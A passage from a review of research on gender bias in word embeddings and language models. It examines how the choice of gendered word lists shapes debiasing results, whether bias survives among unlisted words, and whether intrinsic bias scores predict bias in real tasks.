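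## How much the choice of words changes the result

Replacing a gender lexicon is worthwhile only if its words affect the result. One view is that they hardly do, because English has many pairs that differ mainly in gender and any sensible selection should capture much the same thing. Of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find the gender direction, nine each correctly sorted between 84% and 93% of the words that crowd workers considered gendered by definition. The opposing view is that the list determines what counts as gender and as bias, so another list could reverse a study's conclusion.

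Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that defining gender by *king*–*queen* instead of *man*–*woman* would barely change their own measure of bias. But they also argue that choosing which words to debias matters as much as the debiasing method. These claims are compatible because choosing the pairs that define gender is a different decision from choosing which words a method leaves alone.

### How 218 words became 6,449

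Hard debiasing exempts a list of words that Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled by filtering dictionary definitions and then choosing among the candidates by hand, a choice they call subjective. A word became a candidate if WordNet's definition of its most common sense contained any of 14 terms, such as *female*, *man* or *sister*.

Searching definitions for gendered words gave hundreds of candidates, including mistakes such as *mating*, whose definition mentions "a male and female". Other cases were less clear, because the researchers knew that some women have beards, that men have some estrogen and that some rabbis are women. *Beard* and *estrogen* are on the final list of 218 words, but *rabbi* is not. *Nursing* was hard to classify because it has a single vector for two senses, a profession open to anyone and breastfeeding, which only women do.

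To extend the list to the full vocabulary, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the 218 words. Its accuracy was well over 99%, but neutral words outnumbered gendered ones by 120 to 1, so calling every word neutral would have scored about as well. The F-score is more informative because it combines the share of gendered words the classifier found with the share of words it labeled gendered that were correct. It was only 0.627. If the two shares were equal, the classifier missed more than a third of the gendered words, and more than a third of the words it labeled gendered were neutral. The classifier added 6,231 words to the list, for a total of 6,449.

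Ethayarajh and colleagues found *wolf_cub* and *Au_Lait* on the extended list. They also reported that *godfather* was missing, although it is one of the 218 words printed in the paper, so the published file apparently doesn't match the paper.

They then used the same debiasing method but chose the exempt words differently. Their rule uses two directions, one from pairs that are gendered by definition, such as *man*–*woman*, and one from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor*–*midwife*. A word is exempt if it lies at least as far along the first direction as along the second. The table shows how many strongly gendered analogies remained after debiasing.

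| How the exempt words were chosen | Appropriate analogies kept | Stereotyped analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Extended list of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Rule with two directions | 94.9% | 36.7% |

This is the largest effect of a word list on debiasing in any of the experiments. It probably overstates the difference, because the rule learned its second direction from stereotyped analogies, the same kind of item the test counts. The 80% is also surprisingly high, since a stereotyped pair should survive only if at least one of its words is exempt. Most stereotyped pairs disappeared in the original evaluation, although that test generated new pairs after debiasing instead of checking the old ones.

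### 178 lists from 18 papers

The broadest study of word lists, *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), covers lists used to measure bias rather than remove it. It collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers and traced their origins. Some papers used several sources.

| Source of the words | Papers |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the text under study | 7 |
| Reused from earlier research on bias | 7 |
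| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Chosen by the researchers | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Suggested or checked by crowd workers | 2 |
| Taken from population data, such as a census | 2 |

Some of the lists partly build in the result they are meant to test. One list for domestic work contains *mom* and *mum*, so a researcher who uses it will find a link between women and housework even in text that has none.

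Antoniak and Mimno tested whether the choice of word list could change a study's conclusion, using the hypothetical question of whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word vectors on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and 136,000 reviews of history books and biographies, and measured how close six published lists of female words were to the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. The two genres differed greatly with some lists and not significantly with others. The variation came mainly from the history and biography reviews.

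One of the six lists contains stereotyped words such as *nanny* and *socialite* instead of words that mean women, so part of the variation may arise because that list measures something different. But the other five also vary, from pronouns to words such as *nun*, *heroine* and *businesswoman*, and a researcher could plausibly have picked any of them.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured coherence, their term for how well a pair of word lists separates the genders. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction the two lists define and compared the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Wikipedia text, family words such as *sister* and *brother* scored 0.91. Another published pair of lists, with *countrywoman*, *sororal* and *witches* on one side and *countryman*, *fraternal* and *wizards* on the other, scored 0.38.

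### Shuffling the pairs

Methods that compute a gender direction from word pairs depend on how the words are matched. Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for gender and one for whether the word is a pronoun or a noun. *She* is (1, 1), *he* is (−1, 1), *woman* is (1, −1) and *man* is (−1, −1).

| Pairing | Differences | Share of variation due to gender |
|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he*, *woman*–*man* | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 100% |
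| *she*–*man*, *woman*–*he* | (2, 2) and (2, −2) | 50% |

The words are the same in both rows, but the second pairing mixes gender with grammar, and no direction stands out.

Antoniak and Mimno tested the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues on a small collection of *New York Times* articles. With the correct pairs, one direction dominated, with *herself*, *she* and *pregnant* at one end and *himself*, *his* and *baseball* at the other. When they shuffled the pairs, no single direction dominated, and *son*, *father*, *mother* and *aunt* all ended up together, so the main direction seemed to reflect family more than gender.

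Pairing words carefully doesn't always help. For social class, shuffling pairs such as *richest*–*poorest* produced a more dominant direction than the original pairs did, and shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

A team at the University of Amsterdam, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study and reproduced most of its results. They had to rewrite all the code because the original was not public, and they got missing details from Antoniak in a long email exchange. The female lists again gave widely varying scores, and shuffling flattened the dominant direction, with some exceptions. But even with the correct pairs, their gender direction had *food*, *water* and *safety* near *she* at one end and *pitcher* and *catcher* near *his* at the other. A collection of about 7 million words may be too small to give a clean direction,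 in which case the instability would be less severe for models trained on far more text.

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) found that changing the word lists affected some bias scores for contextual models much more than others. In one test of BERT, shortening the lists lowered the score linking men and women to career and family from 1.00 to 0.54, which was no longer significant. The score for gender and occupations stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 whichever version of the lists they used. A programming error had a larger effect on the career and family score for ELMo, an early contextual model. Earlier researchers had reported −0.38 because their code retrieved the wrong vectors, and the corrected score was 1.38. Husse and Spitz conclude that published results disagree less once such errors are fixed, but that small choices, including the choice of words, still have a substantial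 effect.

### Why similar lists give different results

**Frequency.** WEAT compares cosines, and a cosine depends on the length of each vector. For a single word *w* and one pair, the score is

$$\cos(\vec w,\vec x)-\cos(\vec w,\vec y)=\frac{1}{\lVert\vec w\rVert}\left(\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec x}{\lVert\vec x\rVert}-\frac{\vec w\cdot\vec y}{\lVert\vec y\rVert}\right)$$

Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition and assumptions, an unbiased word *w* has equal dot products with *x* and *y*. But WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot products by the vectors' lengths, and a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs. Suppose both dot products are 1, *w* has length 1, and *x* and *y* have lengths 2 and 2.5. The cosines are then 0.5 and 0.4, so WEAT measures a bias that isn't there. The problem is small for pairs such as *man* and *woman*, which occur about equally often, and larger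 for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

They also show that someone could manipulate the test by choosing the gender words. With *masculine* and *feminine*, *door* is more masculine than *curtain*, but with *man* and *woman* it is more feminine. Both results count as highly significant and have the maximum effect size of 2. The effect size is the gap between the two target words divided by their standard deviation, which for two words is always half the gap, so even a tiny gap gives 2. Published tests are harder to manipulate because they usually have several words in each list, so the example doesn't show that any published result is wrong.

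Their own measure avoids dividing by the length of *x* or *y*. It is robust to the choice of pair as long as all the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the difference vectors are not that similar in practice, partly because each pair has its own associations and some words have several senses.

In *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (2019), Sedoc and Ungar tested lists that combine pronouns, nouns and names. Contextual models produce a new vector each time a word occurs, so a principal component analysis can work with just two words. The vectors for *man* and *woman* separated cleanly along the main direction. When *boy* and *girl* were added, it separated adults from children, and when *Mary* and *John* were added instead, it separated names from other words. *Male* and *female* did badly even on their own, perhaps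 because writers use them mostly for animals or for exceptions, as in "male model".

These failures depend on the method. Sedoc and Ungar pooled the vectors of all the words, whereas hard debiasing first subtracts one member of each pair from the other. The differences between *man* and *woman* and between *boy* and *girl* contain little information about age, so adding *boy*–*girl* should do much less harm in hard debiasing.

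**Marked feminine forms.** A pair that combines a common word with a rare feminine one, such as *manager*–*manageress*, can cancel the effect of CDA. Suppose a text has 100 sentences about managers, 80 with *he* and 20 with *she*, and never uses *manageress*:

| | *manager* with *he* | *manager* with *she* | Share with *he* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| With copy, *manager* not on the list | 100 | 100 | 50% |
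| With copy, *manager*–*manageress* on the list | 80 | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, all 100 copied sentences are about a *manageress*, so *manager* is as masculine as before. Lu and colleagues' list also includes *poet*–*poetess*, *murderer*–*murderess* and *millionaire*–*millionairess*. Leaving these pairs out would have reduced the gender bias of words like *manager* and *poet* more than including them.

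### Experiments on debiasing itself

Few researchers have varied the list and measured how well debiasing then works. Most of those who have used conceptors, a softer version of projection. Where hard debiasing deletes a direction, a conceptor shrinks every direction according to how much the listed words vary along it. A direction with variance σ keeps this share of its length:

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha^2\sigma}$$

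With α at 1, the method keeps 20% of a vector's component along a direction with a variance of 4, and 80% along one with a variance of 0.25. Changing the word list changes the variances and therefore what the method removes.

*Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) compared a short list of pronouns and family words with a longer list. In one test, the effect size after debiasing was 0.70 with the short list and 0.06 with the long one.

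A longer list doesn't always work better, because one kind of word can dominate it. In a list of 10 pronouns and 990 names, the names largely determine the result. Sedoc and Ungar therefore compute a separate conceptor for each kind of word and combine them with a logical OR, which gives short and long lists equal weight. They report better debiasing this way, but their evidence consists of plots of a few words.

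Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, tested how the choice of word list affects debiasing in BERT and GPT models. They used a list of common words such as *daughter* and *son*, a list that added rarer words such as *cowgirls*, and a list of names such as *Emylee*. They tried each list alone, all three pooled, and all three combined with a logical OR. They also tried removing words whose vectors lay far from the rest. The best results came from removing these outliers, combining the lists with OR, and taking example sentences from a cleaner collection of text. Because they tried so many combinations, some of the best one's advantage may be luck.

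Yifei and colleagues also blame the wrong choice of words for an earlier finding that conceptors work unreliably on BERT. But they fixed errors in the earlier code and changed how the method handles words that BERT splits into pieces, so the choice of words may not be the whole explanation.

With other methods, the effect of the list varies. Tokpo and Calders's automatically expanded list did almost as well as the handmade one on biographies, but clearly worse on online comments. Context-Debias kept more than half of its gain on one test even with scrambled lists, so some of the apparent benefit of a carefully chosen list may come from the additional training.

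The word list may also affect which examples a model gets worse at. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) reports that CDA reduced performance more on test examples containing gendered words than on those containing occupations. Context-Debias, which also uses a list of occupations, reduced performance most on examples containing occupations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two methods differ in much more than their lists.

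Direct comparisons of word lists are no more common in recent work. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) uses different proportions of its given words and finds that BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score generally improves as the proportion rises. This tests the effect of the number of words, but not whether a different list would have worked as well. To avoid relying on human assumptions, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses the model's own vectors to identify words that trigger stereotypes. But it checks those words against only four others (*male*, *man*, *female* and *woman*), which include the pair that Sedoc and Ungar found unsuitable in ELMo.

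### When the treatment and the test share a list

A word list can also make a method look better than it is. Lu and colleagues create their test sentence pairs with the same swap that the naive version of CDA applies to the training text. A model that learns to treat both versions of a sentence alike will score well on the test even if it remains biased about every word the swap leaves out. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and it helps explain why the naive version did so much better on their test than the grammatical one.

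Testing a method on the words it treated is still useful, because a method that fails on those words doesn't work at all. But success on them is weak evidence that it works on other words. In Webster and colleagues' experiments, for example, CDA had hardly any effect on first names.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using a separate set of 23 word pairs to choose the words for one of their tests, but these are mostly family terms, and some, such as *boy*–*girl*, are also among the ten pairs used for hard debiasing. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still uses similar words for mitigation and testing. It trains models further on CDA text, in which gendered terms are balanced, and measures bias by the probabilities the models give to such terms.

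### The case for keeping lists

The best argument for word lists is that people can read and correct them. Anyone can see that *wolf_cub* doesn't belong on a list of gendered words and delete it, whereas a biased set of training labels is much harder to repair. Lists take time to compile, and Stańczak and Augenstein point out that it isn't always clear which category a word belongs in. But any method has to settle such cases, and a list at least records the decision.

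Antoniak and Mimno criticize seed lists but consider them useful and "probably unavoidable". They recommend that researchers trace where a list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it in full with the reasons for its design. Publication matters because the main advantage of a list over a learned method is that readers can inspect it. These precautions are far from routine. Some of the lists Antoniak and Mimno collected existed only in program code, and they couldn't find one list in full.

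### An experiment that could settle the dispute

An experiment to decide between the two views would vary the list and the debiasing method independently. Several teams could each compile a list from the same instructions without seeing the others' work. Researchers would apply every list with every method, such as CDA, projection and an output constraint, to the same model, and repeat each combination with several random seeds. Scrambled lists would show how much of the improvement comes from additional training alone. The tests would use words that appear on none of the lists, along with real tasks such as classifying biographies.

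The existing experiments suggest that common pairs such as *she*–*he* are largely interchangeable, but that the choice of words to exempt or swap matters much more. The overall effect seems to fall between two extremes: switching lists could change the results no more than switching random seeds does, or it could change which method comes out best, in which case published rankings of methods would hold only for the lists they used. None of the experiments combines independent lists, several methods and tests on unlisted words.

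## Whether bias remains among words that are not on the list

After hard debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but its nearest neighbours can still include *receptionist* and *caregiver*. None of these three words is on a list of gendered words, but all leaned feminine before debiasing. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked for this indirect bias only informally. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of it remains and concluded that debiasing had mostly hidden it.

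### Recovering a word's former gender

Gonen and Goldberg compared the published hard-debiased Google News vectors with the untreated originals. They also compared the published gender-neutral GloVe vectors, which confine gender to one number in each vector, with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They kept only frequent words and dropped every word on the original developers' lists of gendered words, which left 26,189 words in the Google News embedding and 47,698 in the GloVe embedding. They defined a word's former gender by the side of the *he*–*she* direction on which it lay in the untreated vectors.

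For the clustering test, they took the 500 words that had leaned most masculine and the 500 that had leaned most feminine, and split them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors without using labels. For the classifier test, they took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender, trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 of them and used it to predict which way the other 4,000 had leaned. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned masculine, and correlated this count with the word's own former leaning.

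| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers former gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests with first names instead of words such as *girl*, which the debiasing methods handle well. In both debiased embeddings, men's and women's names still differed significantly in their associations with career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts.

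Not all of this is stereotype. The most feminine words in the Google News test include *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and a vector for *mums* should encode gender. But the 1,000 words also include *diets*, *watercolors*, *grinning* and *playable*, whose meanings don't involve gender.

### Why the neighbours stay the same

The cosine of two vectors *w* and *v* of length 1 is the sum of a gender part and everything else:

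$$\cos(\vec w,\vec v) = w_g v_g + \vec w_{\perp}\cdot\vec v_{\perp}$$

Here $w_g$ and $v_g$ are the components along the gender direction, and $\vec w_{\perp}$ and $\vec v_{\perp}$ are the rest of each vector. Hard debiasing deletes only the first term, $w_g v_g$. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.60 and gender components of 0.20 and 0.25, well above the average of 0.08 for occupations in the Google News vectors. Gender then contributes only 0.05 to the cosine. After deletion and rescaling, the cosine is 0.58, so the two words are still close neighbours.

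Most pairs of neutral words keep nearly the same similarity after debiasing, so words that had the same gender bias stay close to each other. *Receptionist* and *softball* are an exception. They lost 67% of their similarity in Bolukbasi and colleagues' calculation, presumably because they had little in common apart from gender.

Gonen and Goldberg consider similarity between the vectors of words associated with the same gender more dangerous than a link between *nurse* and *she*. A program that learns from past hiring decisions can favour men without using a gendered word. If it learns to prefer some words typical of men's CVs, it can extend that preference to other words with similar vectors.

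### Eight treatments compared

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues tested whether changing the training text works better than editing the vectors. They trained word2vec vectors on Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and on Wikipedia, and compared five versions of word swapping with three of hard debiasing. The table gives WEAT effect sizes, where 0 means no difference between the genders.

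| Treatment | Arts and sciences, news | Arts and sciences, Wikipedia | Career and family, news | Career and family, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.74 | 1.88 |
| Naive CDA | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Grammatical CDA | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| CDA with name pairs | 0.34 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| Grammatical CDS | 1.31 | 1.53 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| CDS with name pairs | 0.48 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
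| Hard debiasing, one direction | 0.31 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.81 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions and name pairs | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The career and family test uses first names, and swapping without name pairs hardly affected it. Hard debiasing with name pairs did best on that test in both collections.

The ranking reversed for indirect bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender leanings, reduced their vectors to two dimensions, clustered them, and scored the clusters by V-measure, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to gender and 1 if they match it exactly. CDS with name pairs lowered the score by 58% on news text, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Hard debiasing with the same names lowered it by only 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia.

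A longer list therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself. The gain depends on the stage at which the names are used. Hard debiasing used them as extra pairs to equalise, which changes the names' vectors but not those of the neutral words. Swapping the names in the text changes the contexts in which all the other words appear, so it changes the neutral words' vectors too.

The drops of 58% and 39% sound larger than they are. If the clusters are equal in size and the errors fall evenly, a V-measure *V* corresponds to a share *p* of words in the wrong cluster such that

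$$V = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A score of 0.420 on news text would then mean that about 86% of the words are still grouped by their former gender even after the best treatment, and 0.609 on Wikipedia would mean about 92%. A classifier trained on 1,000 words gave a similar result on Wikipedia, recovering the former gender of 88.9% of 4,000 other words.

Swapping had a clear advantage on legitimate gender analogies, where it reduced errors and hard debiasing greatly increased them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that stereotypes had been causing errors in the untreated vectors. The treatments hardly differed on two general measures of quality. Correlations with human judgements of word similarity changed by no more than 0.01, and no treatment improved the classification of film reviews by more than 1.1 points.

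### Removing more than one direction

One reply to Gonen and Goldberg is that hard debiasing removes too little. Both researchers helped develop INLP, which removes one learned direction after another. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on GloVe vectors after 35 rounds of INLP. The V-measure for the 4,000 words with the strongest gender leanings fell from 1 to 0.003. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, although a small neural network could still recover gender.

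These words came from the same 15,000 that supplied INLP's training examples, so the clustering result is weak evidence about other words. The neighbour test on professions improved much less, with the correlation falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Double-Hard Debias* that word frequency distorts the gender direction. They trained GloVe vectors twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences containing *boy*. The length of the difference between the vectors for *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*, although nothing about gender had changed.

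Their remedy is to delete a direction related to word frequency before applying hard debiasing. To find it, they delete the main directions of variation in the vectors one at a time, each time applying hard debiasing and clustering the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words. They choose the direction whose removal makes the clusters match gender least.

| Vectors | Words per gender | Untreated | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard Debias |
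|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 500 | 100.0% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| GloVe | 1,000 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| word2vec | 500 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| word2vec | 1,000 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 56.7% |

Double-Hard Debias chooses which direction to remove by running a clustering test on 500 words per gender, and is then evaluated with the same test on the same words. The rows with 1,000 words per gender are more convincing, because half of those words were not used to choose the direction. Results from a coreference system are better evidence. The gap on the harder WinoBias sentences was 29.0 points with GloVe, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 after Double-Hard Debias. But the WEAT effect size for names with career and family fell only from 1.81 to 1.53, about the same as with hard debiasing, so associations can evidently remain even when clustering is close to chance.

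The table also gives some reason to doubt the original finding. After hard debiasing, the word2vec clusters in the table matched gender for 74.3% of words, compared with 92.5% in Gonen and Goldberg's test. Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length 1 first, which may partly explain the lower figure.

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, repeated the clustering test on 91 stereotyped professions. They trained on a small text, and the untreated vectors scored only 58%, so no method had much bias to remove. When they merged the words of each gendered pair, such as *he* and *she*, into a single word before training, the professions clustered by gender as much as before. They suspect that first names carry the bias, which fits Hall Maudslay and colleagues' results, but masking names alone made no clear difference.

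### Probing contextual models

Researchers can't repeat the test exactly on a contextual model, because a word's vector changes with its context. Instead, they probe the vectors of whole texts, usually the biographies in Bias in Bios. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a neural network predicted the subject's gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The biographies contain pronouns, and a model that processes them correctly should encode gender, so this accuracy isn't evidence of stereotyping.

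LEACE and INLP protect only against linear classifiers, and several later methods are designed to stop non-linear ones as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods on BERT's biography vectors. Even after the best of these, a probe could still predict gender at 8 points above chance, or 14 points if BERT had been fine-tuned to recognise professions. One of those methods, KRaM, had come within 3 points of chance in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Akbari and colleagues reported the best result from several probes, which may explain some of the difference. One probe's failure does not show that the gender information is gone, because another probe may still find it.

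Newer methods bring the accuracy of predicting gender close to chance with less and less loss of profession accuracy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, removing almost all gender information from BERT's vectors cut the accuracy of profession classifiers from 80.0% to between 51% and 66%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) kept profession accuracy at about 74%, while gender could be predicted with 56% accuracy. The method trains one network to produce a vector that is independent of gender, and a second network to rebuild the original from that vector and the gender label. This encourages the first network to preserve everything except gender. On vectors from DeepSeek, a newer language model, accuracy was 76% for profession and 57% for gender.

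Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure did little damage to DeepSeek's vectors if the method could use profession labels. They infer that the damage comes from what a particular model has learned rather than from an unavoidable link between gender and profession in the world. That seems right for most of the damage, though Simai and colleagues warn that gender can be entangled with content a task needs, and that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness.

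Safety training can hide bias in chat models by changing their answers without changing the associations behind them. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that such training suppresses stereotypes mainly on tasks that look like bias tests. On a decision-making task, models refused 16.1% of the prompts on average, but when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option about 98% of the time. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that label an ambiguous figure as male even in occupations held mostly by women, although their internal vectors contain a female signal.

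In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), small neural networks used as probes could usually predict from a model's internal states whether it would choose a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". Unlike a probe for gender alone, these probes link the model's internal states to its behaviour.

### Harmful residue and ordinary meaning

Hall Maudslay and colleagues doubt that debiasing should remove every indirect association. *Engineer* and *car* both lean masculine, but they are also related because engineers design cars. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about *chemist*. As long as it is close to other scientific words, some of its neighbours will be words that leaned masculine before debiasing.

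The recovery tests have a serious problem because their labels come from the words' former gender leanings, which follow subject matter. The masculine words in Gonen and Goldberg's test include *teammates*, *training_camp* and *knee_surgery*. A classifier that had learned only to recognise sport would label all three correctly, even if the vectors held no trace of gender. Recovering the labels therefore proves that the old associations can be predicted from what remains in the vectors, which a biased hiring program could exploit, but not that what remains is itself a bias.

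*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) proposes a measure of indirect bias that counts "illicit proximities", which are similarities that gender creates between neutral words. Yarrabelly and colleagues do not use it because it penalises stereotyped words for being neighbours even when their meanings are close.

If someone could randomise the gender of every person in the training text, any similarity that remained between words would come from something other than gender. *Engineer* and *car* should stay close, while *receptionist* and *softball* should drift apart. CDS with name pairs is a rough version of this experiment, and its result suggests that much of the 88.9% recovered on Wikipedia is ordinary meaning. How much is unclear, because the swap leaves in place clues such as *breastfeed* and unlisted nicknames.

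When a model is in use, the remaining bias matters if it wrongly changes how the model treats someone. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, stress that a difference in how models encode a group is not in itself evidence of discrimination. Researchers can test for a causal link by editing the vectors and checking the output. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) did this with a small recurrent language model and found that changing bias in its input embeddings also changed its bias in later tasks.

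The other approach is to vary a detail that has no bearing on the person. *Guilt by Association*, on which Gonen also worked, gave nine language models sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Shopping at the store would be some evidence about gender, but walking past it is hardly any. When people passed by or encountered things associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across masculine and feminine associations, the shift was 73% as large as when the person shopped at the store or took part in the activity. The meaning of these sentences can't justify a shift that large, though it would harm someone only if a system acted on the guess.

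## Whether debiasing changes behaviour in real tasks, and what it costs

Developers debias a model so that software built on it will treat people fairly. Most studies check this only indirectly, with tests such as WEAT or StereoSet, on the assumption that a better score means fairer behaviour in real tasks. Many also report that debiasing leaves the model about as capable as before, but researchers dispute both this finding and the assumption about scores.

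### Five methods on the same tests

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared CDA, INLP, SentenceDebias, Self-Debias and dropout on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and Webster and colleagues had found that increasing it weakens gender associations. To apply CDA and dropout, Meade and colleagues trained the finished models further on Wikipedia text.

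The table shows the gender results for BERT-base and GPT-2 small. The last column is the average score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. Self-Debias has no SEAT or GLUE score because it changes a model's output rather than its vectors.

| Model | Treatment | SEAT (ideal 0) | StereoSet (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
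| BERT | None | 0.62 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.5 | 77.7 |
| BERT | CDA | 0.72 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.1 | 77.5 |
| BERT | Dropout | 0.77 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.2 | 76.3 |
| BERT | INLP | 0.20 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| BERT | SentenceDebias | 0.43 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.5 | 77.8 |
| BERT | Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.11 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 0.48 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 | 74.2 |
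| GPT-2 | Dropout | 0.48 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 | INLP | 0.12 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-2 | SentenceDebias | 0.25 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-2 | Self-Debias | – | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 | – |

Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it also worked consistently for race and religion. For gender alone, INLP scored closer to the ideal than Self-Debias on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in both models. CDA had worked well in small coreference systems, but it had little effect here and worsened GPT-2's StereoSet score.

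How much debiasing harms a model depends on how its ability is measured. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its average GLUE score by only 0.4 points. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever a task needs. If so, debiasing does little harm to a fine-tuned classifier but may do a lot to a model that generates text. Fine-tuning might also let the model relearn the bias.

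Perplexity can also hide harm caused by debiasing. BERT's perplexity improved after CDA and dropout, probably because of the extra training on Wikipedia, also the source of the test text. A fair comparison would need a model with the same extra training on unaltered text.

### Do intrinsic scores predict behaviour?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the first claim directly on word embeddings. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, measured their bias with WEAT, and then pushed the bias up or down in two ways:

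- They removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing either sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or sentences that went against one.
- They used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart.

The researchers avoided hard debiasing because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves most words with the same neighbours. They then used each set of vectors in a coreference system or a hate speech detector, keeping the vectors fixed. If WEAT scores predicted bias in these tasks, vectors with lower scores would produce smaller gaps between the genders.

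Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores did not generally correlate with bias in the task. The correlation was moderate and positive for coreference with word2vec, but absent with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets the detector found) rose with WEAT scores when the researchers altered the vectors, but fell as WEAT scores rose when they altered the text. None of the gender experiments in Spanish showed a positive correlation.

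The choice of embedding method could reverse the direction of bias. Before any changes, the English detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women when it used fastText, but 4 points lower when it used word2vec.

One possible explanation is that the tests measured different biases, since WEAT's words for careers and families have little to do with hateful tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from the task tests. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to highly with the WinoBias gap, but still little or not at all with the hate speech gap. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 had a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias.

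Results for contextual models are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with bias measured on Bias in Bios, but CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. This is weak evidence either way, because with only five models a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

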